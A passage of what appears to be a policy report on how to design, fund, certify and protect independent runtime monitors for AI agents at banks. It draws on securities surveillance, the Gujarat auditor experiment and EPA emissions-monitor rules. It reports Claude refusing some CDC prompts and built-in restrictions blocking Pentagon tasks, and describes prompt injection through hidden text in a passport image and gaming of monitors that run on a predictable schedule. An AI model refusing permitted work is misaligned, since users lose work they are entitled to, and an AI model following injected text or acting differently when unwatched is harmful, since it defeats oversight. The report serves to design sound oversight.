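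**Delayed traces** arrive after the fraudster's account has opened, perhaps overnight. They work well for finding skewed refusals, where a day's delay hardly matters, but a small sample of them may not be enough. Suppose the agent refuses 15% of applicants from one district and 10% from elsewhere, and the district supplies a tenth of all applicants. A 1% sample would include about 150 of the district's applications a month, too few to rule out chance, while the full set would include 15,000, enough to do so. Sampling is even worse for finding rare harm. If there were ten harmful actions a day across fifty banks, a 1% sample would catch about one every ten days. It is better to send the outline of every run and the documents from only a few. The monitor should choose those few at random after the bank has deposited the fingerprints of its logs, so that nobody can alter the chosen runs first.

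The gateway is the best place to start because it requires the least from the vendor and is the only one of the four options that never relies on the vendor for evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Live monitors that rely on a vendor's feed probably can't rule it out either. They can catch an honest vendor's mistakes, but a state that suspects concealment needs records the vendor doesn't control.

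### Who may stop the agent

Stopping an agent can mean holding one call, pausing one run or suspending every run, and the costs differ widely. In the earlier example, holding an honest application cost the bank $10 for an hour or $60 for two days. If the monitor suspended the whole agent and left 5,000 applicants waiting two days, the bank would lose $300,000, as much as it would lose from 150 fraudulent accounts at $2,000 each. A suspension therefore makes sense only when something has gone badly wrong.

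Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can do damage even when the agent is misbehaving. If an agent has taken money out of one account but not yet paid it into another, freezing the agent leaves the customer without the money. Banking software often avoids this by grouping steps into a transaction, so that either all take effect or none do. Vendors should have to mark the points where their agents can safely stop.

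Checks designed for one kind of customer can also obstruct another. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence. A fault in a widely used monitor could do far more harm. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

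A monitor that cannot stop anything may only document the damage. If it sends an alert at midnight and the compliance desk opens at nine, a fraudster has nine hours to use an account.

A sensible compromise is to let the monitor's software hold a single call for a limited time while the bank's compliance staff decide whether to release it. If the agent then tries another route to the same result, the monitor's staff could pause the run. Only the bank, its regulator and the vendor should be able to suspend the whole agent. The vendor should keep this power because it may be the first to learn of a flaw. The bank can suspend the agent without the vendor's help by withdrawing the agent's passwords, if no other software shares them. Letting the monitor hold even one call would depart from US securities rules, under which brokers keep exclusive control of the checks on their orders.

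### The monitor as a target

A monitor serving all fifty banks would cover 250,000 applications a day. If it kept full traces for 30 days, it would store the passports and credit files of 7.5 million applicants, making it a more attractive target for criminals than the fifty banks themselves. A criminal who broke in could also silence the alerts at one bank before robbing it, or hold every call at all fifty banks and demand a ransom.

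Attackers have exploited monitoring software before. In 2020, investigators found malicious code in an update to Orion, which companies and agencies used to monitor their networks. Its maker, SolarWinds, had sent the update to as many as 18,000 customers, and the attackers used it to enter several US federal agencies. Monitoring software attracts attackers partly because it needs wide access to work.

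Attackers can also reach a monitor through the material it reads. The hidden text in the passport photograph could mislead both the monitor and the agent into treating the application as already cleared. Since the monitor has to read hostile material, its designers should limit what it can do once deceived. If it has no passwords to the banks' systems and can reply only "allow", "hold" or "refuse", the worst outcome is a missed fraud or a needless delay.

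The amount of stored data is easier to control. The bank already keeps the official trace, so the monitor could delete its copy after a day unless it had flagged the run. That would reduce its store from 7.5 million applications to 250,000. Each bank could also have a separate monitor with its own encryption keys, so that a break-in would expose only one bank's data. But separate monitors could not detect the same forged passport at several banks unless the banks shared coded passport numbers.

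A vendor is entitled to refuse a monitor that is less secure than its own systems, so the monitor's supplier needs security duties as strict as the vendor's. GSA's March draft contained several suitable duties, which would have required vendors to log and justify each time a person looked at government data, keep that data apart from other customers' data, report incidents within 72 hours and delete the data when the contract ended. The final clause also binds subcontractors that operate or monitor a language model handling government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), so it would probably apply to a subcontractor that ran a monitor for a federal agency's agent.

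### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the best-known dispute over a vendor's control of AI in government, Anthropic wanted to restrict what the Pentagon did with Claude. In the resulting lawsuits, both sides had to explain what a vendor can see and do after delivery.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's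 products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk.

The government holds that a supplier must not have a veto over military operations. According to MeriTalk, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the Pentagon could choose another vendor but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had based much of its case on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude in military systems, but it backed away from that claim. The court found that Anthropic had no such access, could not directly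 see how the Pentagon used the model and could not technically enforce its usage policy.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. It held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the Pentagon thought the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

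The two courts applied different laws, but their views of Anthropic's technical control conflict less than their rulings suggest. A vendor with no access to a running model can still influence the next version. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's decision, it noted that the military relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Independent tests of each update before installation would have eased the concern about updates, but would not have settled who decides about autonomous weapons.

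For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case.

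### GSA's contract clause

GSA's March draft made a similar demand of vendors that sell AI through GSA contracts. It would have let agencies use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing work because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The draft did not require vendors to retrain their models, but the law firm Ward & Berry objected in *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that vendors build safety mechanisms into models during training and cannot easily separate or disable them.

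The June draft omitted both provisions, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. It also exempted trade secrets from the documentation that vendors must hand over, and it gave vendors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before GSA could terminate a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

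GSA issued the clause in late September as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its own regulations before formal rulemaking, and it took effect on 19 October. It covers agents and overrides conflicting vendor terms. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the government may suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with performance problems. The government may also run its own automated tests, and vendors must report within seven days any material change that weakens safeguards or performance.

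These rights are useful to an agency that wants a monitor, but benchmark tests do not show what an agent is doing in a real case. The March draft went further and required vendors to provide a means of human oversight, intervention and traceability. It also let an agency's contractors use the system, so an agency could have hired one to run a monitor. But the agency would have chosen that contractor itself, so the monitor would not have been independent of the agency.

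In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the final clause a significant improvement, while the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, says that parts of it could still keep technology companies out of government work. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worries about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she says could mean very different things to different people. The same vagueness would be more dangerous in a live monitor, because officials could use it to stop an agent whose answers they disliked. A state that demands access for a monitor should therefore list the actions that justify a stop, such as opening an account without an identity match.

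## Choosing who runs the monitor and who pays: trading surveillance

Even when a monitor has good access, who runs it and who pays for it can affect what it reports. US stock markets are a useful example because they divide monitoring between brokers, who check their own orders before sending them, and outside bodies, which later search the whole market's records for patterns that no single broker could see. The industry has fought for years over the cost of the market-wide records, while the cost of the brokers' checks causes little argument.

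### Checks before an order reaches the market

Suppose a client asks a broker to buy 10,000 shares and an employee types 1,000,000. The broker's software compares the order with the client's credit limit and rejects it before it reaches an exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires these checks under Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the checks must stop apparent mistakes and orders the customer is not allowed to place. Brokers must also keep unauthorised people out of the trading system and send their surveillance staff an immediate report of each completed trade.

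With limited exceptions, the checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade in the broker's name without going through the broker's checks. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, a broker may use another company's software, but SEC staff expect it to keep exclusive control and to investigate the software properly rather than just accept the seller's assurances. A broker can hand particular regulatory checks to a client only if the client is also a broker, is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account.

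A broker's check is not an independent monitor, since the broker chooses it, pays for it and can replace it. The argument for this arrangement is that the firm whose money and licence are at risk should control the check and understand how it works. But in *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that polices brokers under the SEC's supervision, lists common failures by brokers, including using a vendor's tool without knowing how it works and letting a trading venue set their limits.

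Exclusive control doesn't guarantee a working check either. In late July 2012 Knight Capital, a large broker, began installing new trading software but missed one of its eight servers. On 1 August old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, 97 internal emails mentioned the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had a strong financial reason to prevent the failure because it bore the loss itself. A deployer may likewise fail to monitor its AI agent well even when it would suffer from a failure.

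### Surveillance across markets

Some trading misconduct looks harmless when each order is viewed alone. In spoofing, a trader places large buy orders that she intends to cancel, waits for them to push up the price, and then sells at the higher price. If she sells on another exchange, the first exchange sees only cancelled orders, which are extremely common, and the second sees only an ordinary sale.

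FINRA and the exchanges look for such patterns. They are self-regulatory organisations, bodies legally responsible for enforcing the rules on their own members. Required membership matters most for FINRA's independence. A broker that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA and pay its fees, so it can't leave or withhold money because FINRA finds too much.

For a long time these bodies had to combine several incomplete sets of records. The SEC's standard system for requesting data covered only completed trades, so it did not show orders that a spoofer had cancelled. FINRA had an audit trail (a continuous log) for shares, and the options exchanges had another for options. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining these records as cumbersome, slow and prone to error.

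### Twelve years to build one database

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by about a thousand points, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. The SEC and the futures regulator took nearly five months to publish their full account of this "flash crash". *Government in the Dark*, by the securities industry group SIFMA, describes the Consolidated Audit Trail as a response to the crash. The SEC proposed the audit trail less than three weeks after the crash, and in July 2012 it adopted Rule 613, which required it.

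The SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to write a joint plan for the system rather than building it itself, and approved the plan only in November 2016. Under the plan, brokers and exchanges report every step in an order's life, from its receipt through any changes or rerouting to its execution or cancellation. The system links these reports so that a regulator can follow one order through several firms. Brokers send their reports by the following morning, so the audit trail can help somebody find a bad order but can't stop it.

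In January 2017 the exchanges and FINRA chose Thesys Technologies as the contractor. They missed the November 2017 deadline for their own first reports and began reporting a year late. In early 2019 they replaced Thesys with FINRA, which set up a subsidiary to do the work. The SEC then proposed to limit how much of the cost the exchanges and FINRA could recover from brokers if they missed further deadlines, and it adopted those limits in May 2020. Brokers began reporting that year. The exchanges and FINRA declared the system complete in July 2024, twelve years after the SEC adopted Rule 613.

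Even the finished audit trail would give an incomplete picture of the flash crash. It covers shares and options but not futures, and the regulators' 2010 account gave a central role to a very large sale of futures contracts. A central system for agents would have the same problem. If it covered banks but not payment apps, it would miss the start of a fraud that began in an app and moved to the banks.

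### Why it cost so much

The SEC estimated in 2016 that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million.

Higher volume explains much of the difference. The 2016 plan projected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion events in 2024. If records and events are roughly comparable, the 2025 budget works out at about $1.60 per million records at 2024 volume, compared with $3.80 in the original estimate.

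The SEC has since relaxed its requirements on how quickly the system must link orders, how it treats late reports and how it stores old data. The budget for cloud hosting fell from $159 million for 2025, as of May that year, to $78 million for 2026, according to a fee notice (SEC, 2026). The total budget fell from $228 million to $147 million. Much of the original expense evidently came from requirements that regulators could do without, so a state should find out what each requirement for a monitor would cost before imposing it.

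Many of the firms that paid had little say over the budget. Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs the system, so a company that owns several exchanges gets several votes. FINRA complained that four groups held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers have seats on an advisory committee but no votes, and a federal appeals court held in 2022 that the law allows only the exchanges and FINRA to vote on such committees. FIA PTG, a group of trading firms, argued in *Making the Case for Congressional Oversight Over CAT Funding* (2023) that the system amounted to a tax on trading whose costs Congress did not control.

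### Privacy objections

Under the original plan, brokers would have reported customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. Critics objected to the surveillance and to storing so much valuable data in one place. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

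The SEC scaled back the collection of customer data in stages. In 2020 it let the exchanges and FINRA stop collecting social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In 2025 it let them stop collecting individual Americans' names, addresses and years of birth. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the deletion of older customer data.

The audit trail still gives each customer a coded identifier. A regulator can see that the same unknown person placed orders through three brokers, and can then ask the brokers for the name. Having to ask slows investigations, but the central record keeps most of its value and is much less useful to a thief, so it would have been better to start that way.

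### The court ruling and the position in 2026

The exchanges and FINRA at first paid the whole cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail, partly through loans to CAT LLC, the company they jointly own to run it. In September 2023 the SEC approved a new split, under which the exchanges and FINRA pay one third, the buyer's broker one third, and the seller's broker one third. SIFMA complained that brokers would bear more than 80% of the cost, according to CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023). That exceeds their formal two-thirds share, presumably because brokers also fund FINRA.

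In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down this approval. The court objected that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, and had left the system's actual costs out of its economic analysis. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) stresses that the court did not object to the three-way division itself.

CAT LLC stopped sending invoices in November 2025 and operated on money it had already collected. Its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) projected that this reserve would run out in the third quarter of 2026, and the company warned the SEC not to assume that the exchanges would lend it more. A dispute over who should pay could therefore have shut down the market's main surveillance database while regulators were relying on it.

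In March 2026 the SEC approved a similar model, but this one bars exchanges from charging members a new fee that directly passes on the exchanges' share of the cost. The American Securities Association and others went back to the same court within days. The model is temporary, since CAT LLC may not bill brokers after 31 March 2028.

The broker on each side of a trade currently pays a fee of $0.000001 per share, or one dollar for a million shares. An options contract usually counts as 100 shares. The fee is low mainly because CAT LLC is using up its existing reserve. It needs $117.5 million for May to December 2026, including money for a new reserve, and is taking $102.4 million of that from the existing reserve. Without that money, the underlying rate would be nearly eight times as high.

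On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the system. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC or a body it chose, and Congress would fund the system through the SEC's budget. SIFMA, FINRA, Nasdaq and the trading firm Citadel had supported this kind of funding, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has said the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027, FTF News reports, which is only a few months before the brokers' fees expire.

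Congressional funding would not necessarily come from ordinary taxpayers. The law already requires the SEC to recover its budget through fees on exchanges, which pass them to brokers, who pass them to customers. The main change would be that Congress would control the spending and could cut a useful budget as well as refuse an extravagant one.

### Local blocking and central pattern-finding for agents

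The same division of labour would suit the fifty banks. Each bank would block suspect actions in its own gateway and send a central body the outline of every run, with a code in place of the passport number. A passport would produce the same code at every bank, and only the banks could link that code to a name. If one code appeared on applications at six banks in a week, the central body would alert all six.

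The central record would also help check the banks' own blocking. If a bank loosened its gateway rule during a busy month, the outlines would show accounts opened without an identity match. The central body would not need the power to stop anything, so a criminal who broke into it could not freeze fifty banks at once.

Processing the data would cost almost nothing. If the agents of fifty banks together take a million actions a day, they produce 365 million records a year, which would cost less than $600 to process at the audit trail's rate of $1.60 per million. Nearly all the money would go on people, security and lawyers. CAT LLC's legal budget for 2026 is $8.9 million. Governing a central body for a few dozen deployers could easily cost more than running it, which is a reason to attach it to an existing regulator.

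The audit trail's overnight schedule would be fast enough for tracing a ring of forged passports, but too slow when agents are breaking into another company's servers. A short list of serious events, such as an agent using a stolen password, should trigger an immediate alert.

The securities rules are a weaker guide to who should control the blocking, because a broker that lets through a mistaken order often loses its own money, while a bank whose agent opens an account in a stranger's name may lose very little. The bank can have exclusive control of a simple rule that an outsider can verify, like the identity check. Exclusive control is harder to defend for a monitor that judges whether a passport is forged, because the bank could cut its costs by choosing one that rarely flags anything, and the outlines would look normal. Somebody else should choose that monitor's supplier, even if the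 bank keeps the power to release a hold.

### The experiment on environmental auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how selection and payment affect an inspector comes from an experiment with factories in western India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state of Gujarat requires plants with a high potential to pollute to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board. Each plant chose its auditor from firms the board had approved, and paid it directly.

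The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed several things together:

- Each plant got an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to pay for real measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to some of the plants and took the same readings again.
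- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on the accuracy of its readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more honestly on plants they were randomly assigned to, and much as before on plants that had hired them. So the improvement can't have come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

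The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. This is perhaps the more important result, since truthful reports are of little use if nobody acts on them.

### What carries over to monitors

Gujarat's old system resembles an obvious design for AI monitoring, in which a state approves a list of suppliers and lets companies choose among them. The approved list didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest. Approval may show that a supplier can find problems, but a supplier that wants repeat business has a reason not to report them. Conflict-of-interest rules can forbid other financial ties between the supplier and its customer, but the supplier still depends on the customer for repeat business as long as the customer hires it.

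A monitor's supplier could favour the bank without lying. If it set the threshold for suspicion a little higher, the bank would get fewer alerts, lower review costs and happier customers, and each setting could pass for a reasonable judgement. The pressure on monitors may therefore be at least as strong as it was on the auditors, though nobody seems to have tested this experimentally.

Paying suppliers from a central pool would be easy to apply to trading surveillance. Random assignment is harder, because a new monitor has to be connected to the bank's gateway and adjusted to its traffic. Terms of about three years would be more practical than yearly changes, and the draw should exclude any supplier that also sells the bank its agent. Random assignment also makes suppliers easier to compare. If three suppliers each watch about seventeen randomly chosen banks and one raises half as many flags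 per million actions as the others, differences between the banks are a less likely explanation, and the regulator knows which supplier to investigate.

Repeat checks are easier for an AI monitor than for a pollution auditor because a trace doesn't change, while a second smoke reading may differ for innocent reasons. They are harder because the monitor's misses are rare. More than half of Gujarat's plants were over the limit, so re-measuring even a few of them was likely to expose a dishonest auditor. The fifty-bank monitor misses one harmful action for every million actions it reads. If a second monitor reread a fifth of all actions, or 200,000 a day, it would find at most one miss every five days and, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, raise about 200 false flags a day. Planting invented cases, such as applications with forged test passports, would be much cheaper. The supplier must not be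 able to recognise them, and the bank must be able to cancel any account opened as a result.

Pay for accuracy also has to count both missed forgeries and false alarms. In Gujarat, the engineers' readings would show an auditor's errors in either direction. If a monitor's supplier earned a bonus only for catching planted forgeries, it would lower the monitor's threshold and send the bank too many false alarms.

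The fall in pollution depended on the state pollution board's power to punish plants, in serious cases by closing them. A blocking monitor prevents some harm directly, but one that only reports will have little effect unless the bank faces a penalty for ignoring it. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A government that copied the central pool but skipped the repeat checks, which cost money every year, might benefit much less than Gujarat did.

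### A worked levy

A levy could follow the audit trail's formula:

rate = (yearly cost + new reserve − reserve already held) / expected volume

Suppose monitoring the fifty banks costs $40 million a year, including repeat checks. Adding a reserve of 25%, as CAT LLC does, brings the first year's total to $50 million. The banks handle 250,000 applications a day, or 91.25 million a year, so the rate is about 55 cents per application. A bank with 5,000 applications a day pays $1 million, and a credit union with 20 pays $4,000. Once the reserve is full, these bills fall to $800,000 and $3,200.

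If the credit union had to hire a monitor itself, it might face a minimum charge of, say, $60,000 a year, or more than $8 per application, because suppliers spend about as much connecting and supporting a small customer as a large one. The levy spreads such costs across the industry, but the credit union would still have to pay for work on its own systems. For a very small deployer, that work could cost more than the levy, so it might make sense for the pool to pay for a standard connection.

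The levy should be per application, not per tool call. A charge on every call would save the bank a little money whenever its agent skipped a second identity check. The audit trail avoids a similar problem by charging for completed trades, but heavy users of the system can then pay too little. The typical number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, and firms pay nothing for a quote that never leads to a trade. If one bank's agent made a hundred calls per application instead of four, the regulator could add a surcharge.

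Volume is also a poor measure of danger. The audit trail weights an options contract a hundred times as heavily as a share, and a levy on agents could likewise weight a large payment more heavily than a new savings account. The levy could also collect part of the money from vendors. That would probably make less difference than it seems, because vendors would add most of their portion to their prices, just as the exchanges wanted to pass on theirs.

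### Four designs compared

The table uses the same credit union, with 7,300 applications a year. All the amounts are illustrative.

| Design | Bias it creates | Cost to the credit union |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor picks and pays | The supplier avoids findings that embarrass the vendor or slow its product | No separate bill, but probably a higher price for the agent |
| The deployer picks from an approved list | The supplier competes to be cheap and quiet, as Gujarat's auditors did | About $60,000 a year |
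| An industry levy pays for assigned monitors | The supplier has less reason to please the bank, but may flag too much if only misses count against it, and has little reason to cut costs | About $4,000 in the first year and $3,200 later, plus any work on its own systems |
| A tax-funded state contract | The supplier tries to please the government, which may want fewer findings about its own agents or more data than safety requires | No fee, but the same work on its own systems |

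Letting the vendor choose the monitor is the easiest arrangement to start and gives the monitor's supplier the best access, including to the model's internal signals. It is acceptable as one layer of protection but not as evidence for a regulator. An approved list is reasonable where the deployer bears most of the harm, because the deployer then wants a monitor that works and mainly needs help identifying one. For agents that can harm third parties, assigning monitors and funding them through a levy looks best, mostly because neither the bank nor the vendor can then punish the supplier for an unwelcome flag.

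The audit trail's history suggests some precautions for such a levy. Before billing begins, the law should state who may charge whom and whether those charged may pass the cost on. The regulator should set a spending ceiling and publish the costs, because a supplier with guaranteed income has little reason to economise. Banks should have a say in the budget but not control it, since control would let them underfund the monitor. A reserve covering several months of costs would keep the monitor running during a lawsuit.

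Tax funding makes the most sense for a trial, when there are too few deployers to share the cost, and for agents that the state itself uses. If a welfare agency uses an AI agent to decide claims, a levy on the agency would only move public money from one budget to another, and letting the agency choose its own monitor would create the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat, where factories chose their own auditors. A body that doesn't answer to the same minister, such as the national audit office, could choose the monitor and hold the budget.

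## Testing and certifying the monitor: emissions monitors

Whoever chooses the monitor's supplier needs evidence that the monitor works when it starts and a year later. US power plants have had to produce such evidence for their pollution monitors since the 1990s. Under the federal Acid Rain Program, a plant must hold one allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits, so a monitor that reads 5% low saves the plant money. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tries to prevent this with detailed rules known as Part 75.

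The plant's owner buys and runs the emissions monitor and hires the people who test it, so the monitor is not independent. The EPA relies instead on tests that leave the owner little room for judgement.

### How a plant certifies its monitor

The owner first sends the EPA and the state a plan that lists every instrument, down to its serial number, and the formulas that turn readings into tons. According to the EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009), the plan must arrive at least 21 days before testing starts. The owner has 45 days after the tests to apply for certification, and the reviewing agency then has 120 days to answer. If it doesn't answer, the monitor counts as certified.

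The rules, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces, describe each test. In one, the monitor reads two gases of known concentration every day for seven days of operation, one near zero and one near the top of its scale. Each reading must differ from the known concentration by no more than 2.5% of the span (roughly the top of the scale), which is 12.5 parts per million (ppm) on a span of 500 ppm. Nobody may adjust the monitor until it has read both gases that day. The test gases must pass through the same filters as the chimney gas, so the test can also reveal a blocked filter.

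In another test, the monitor measures low, middle and high gas concentrations three times each, never the same gas twice in a row. Its average error at each level must be within 5%. A timing test confirms that it can complete a reading every 15 minutes. The owner must also check the software that calculates emissions.

The accuracy of these tests depends on the gas in the cylinders. Producers must show that the true concentration is within 2% of the label, and the EPA (2023) describes a programme for auditing them periodically. The agency's software also runs thousands of automatic checks on the data that plants submit, to find arithmetic errors, missing test results and inconsistencies.

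After certification, the plant repeats the two-gas check every day. The daily limit is looser, at 5% of span for sulphur dioxide. If the monitor fails, its readings do not count until it passes again.

### The accuracy test

A monitor that reads bottled gas correctly may still misread chimney gas, which is hot, wet and unevenly mixed. Testers therefore measure the same chimney gas at the same time as the monitor, with their own instruments, using what the EPA calls a reference method. They make at least nine paired measurements, each lasting at least 21 minutes. They may make more and discard up to three, as long as nine remain and they report the discarded ones.

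The result, called the relative accuracy, is

relative accuracy = (|d| + |c|) / R × 100%

where d is the average difference between the reference method and the monitor, R is the average reference reading, and c is a confidence term that allows for scatter:

c = t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of runs and t comes from a statistical table. Suppose R is 200 ppm, d is 8, s is 6 and there are nine runs, for which t is 2.306. Then c is 2.306 × 6 / 3, or about 4.6, and the relative accuracy is (8 + 4.6) / 200, or 6.3%. The limit is 10%, so the monitor passes. Plants normally repeat this test every six months, but a result of 7.5% or less lets them wait a year.

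The confidence term penalises erratic monitors. If s were 20 instead of 6, the result would be 11.7%, over the limit, even with the same average difference. But when the reference readings average 250 ppm or less, a monitor also passes if the average difference is no more than 15 ppm. The erratic monitor would pass under this low-concentration exception, which doesn't account for scatter.

A separate test detects monitors that read low. If the example monitor averages 8 ppm below the reference method, it fails this test, because 8 is greater than the confidence term of 4.6. The owner may keep using it but must multiply its later readings by 1 + 8/192, or 1.042. A monitor that reads 8 ppm too high gets no correction. The owner already has a reason to fix that error, because high readings use up more allowances.

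### Pessimistic figures for missing data

An owner who expects a week of high emissions might be tempted to let the monitor break down. Part 75 discourages this by replacing the missing data with a substitute figure, which gets higher as the monitor's reliability record gets worse. The eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* gives the rules, and the last column below applies them to an invented plant that normally emits 200 ppm of sulphur dioxide.

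| Share of hours with valid data | Figure for each missing hour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after the gap; for gaps over 24 hours, the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours if that is higher | 200 or 260 ppm |
| 90% to 95% | The same average; for gaps over 8 hours, the 95th percentile if that is higher | 200 or 290 ppm |
| 80% to 90% | The highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | 400 ppm |
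| Below 80% | The highest concentration the plant could emit | 1,500 ppm |

In the worst case, this plant must surrender 7.5 times as many allowances for an hour of missing data as for a normal hour. The strength of this deterrent depends on the price of an allowance, though, and in the EPA's auctions in the early 2020s, an allowance for a ton of sulphur dioxide sold for well under a dollar.

Suspicious gaps do occur where nothing discourages them. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether outdoor air monitors run by local governments tended to shut down when those governments issued air quality alerts, which are based on the governments' own forecasts. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters of monitors that fit this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

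### Volkswagen and the sixth day

Accurate instruments don't help if the polluter behaves differently during the test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads with testing equipment on board. Two were Volkswagen models that had passed the official US test. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times.

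The official emissions test runs cars on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. The company admitted this in September 2015 and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Repeating the same laboratory test would never have exposed the cars. Researchers found the discrepancy between test and road emissions because they measured the cars in ordinary use and had no stake in the result.

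Polluters can also take advantage of a predictable schedule. Many US outdoor monitors for particulates used to run only every sixth day, on dates that the EPA published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare particulate pollution around 1,193 of these sites on days when the monitors were on and off. Pollution was 1.6% higher on the off days. The gap disappeared after a sixth-day monitor closed, and sites that measured every day had no such gap.

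The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, which is when a county had the most to gain. Zou can't show which factories or drivers cut back. Local governments probably contributed, because they were 10% more likely to issue pollution warnings, which ask residents to drive less, on days when the monitors were on.

The EPA estimated in 1993 that a monitoring site cost about $21,000 a year on the old schedule of measuring every sixth day and $41,000 if it measured daily, so six times as many measurements cost about twice as much. Continuous monitoring should be even better value for AI agents. If a monitor can read only some of an agent's runs, it should choose them at random. Otherwise, a bank that uses an agent to process applications could save the doubtful ones for days it knows are unmonitored.

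### Monitors with and without penalties in Surat

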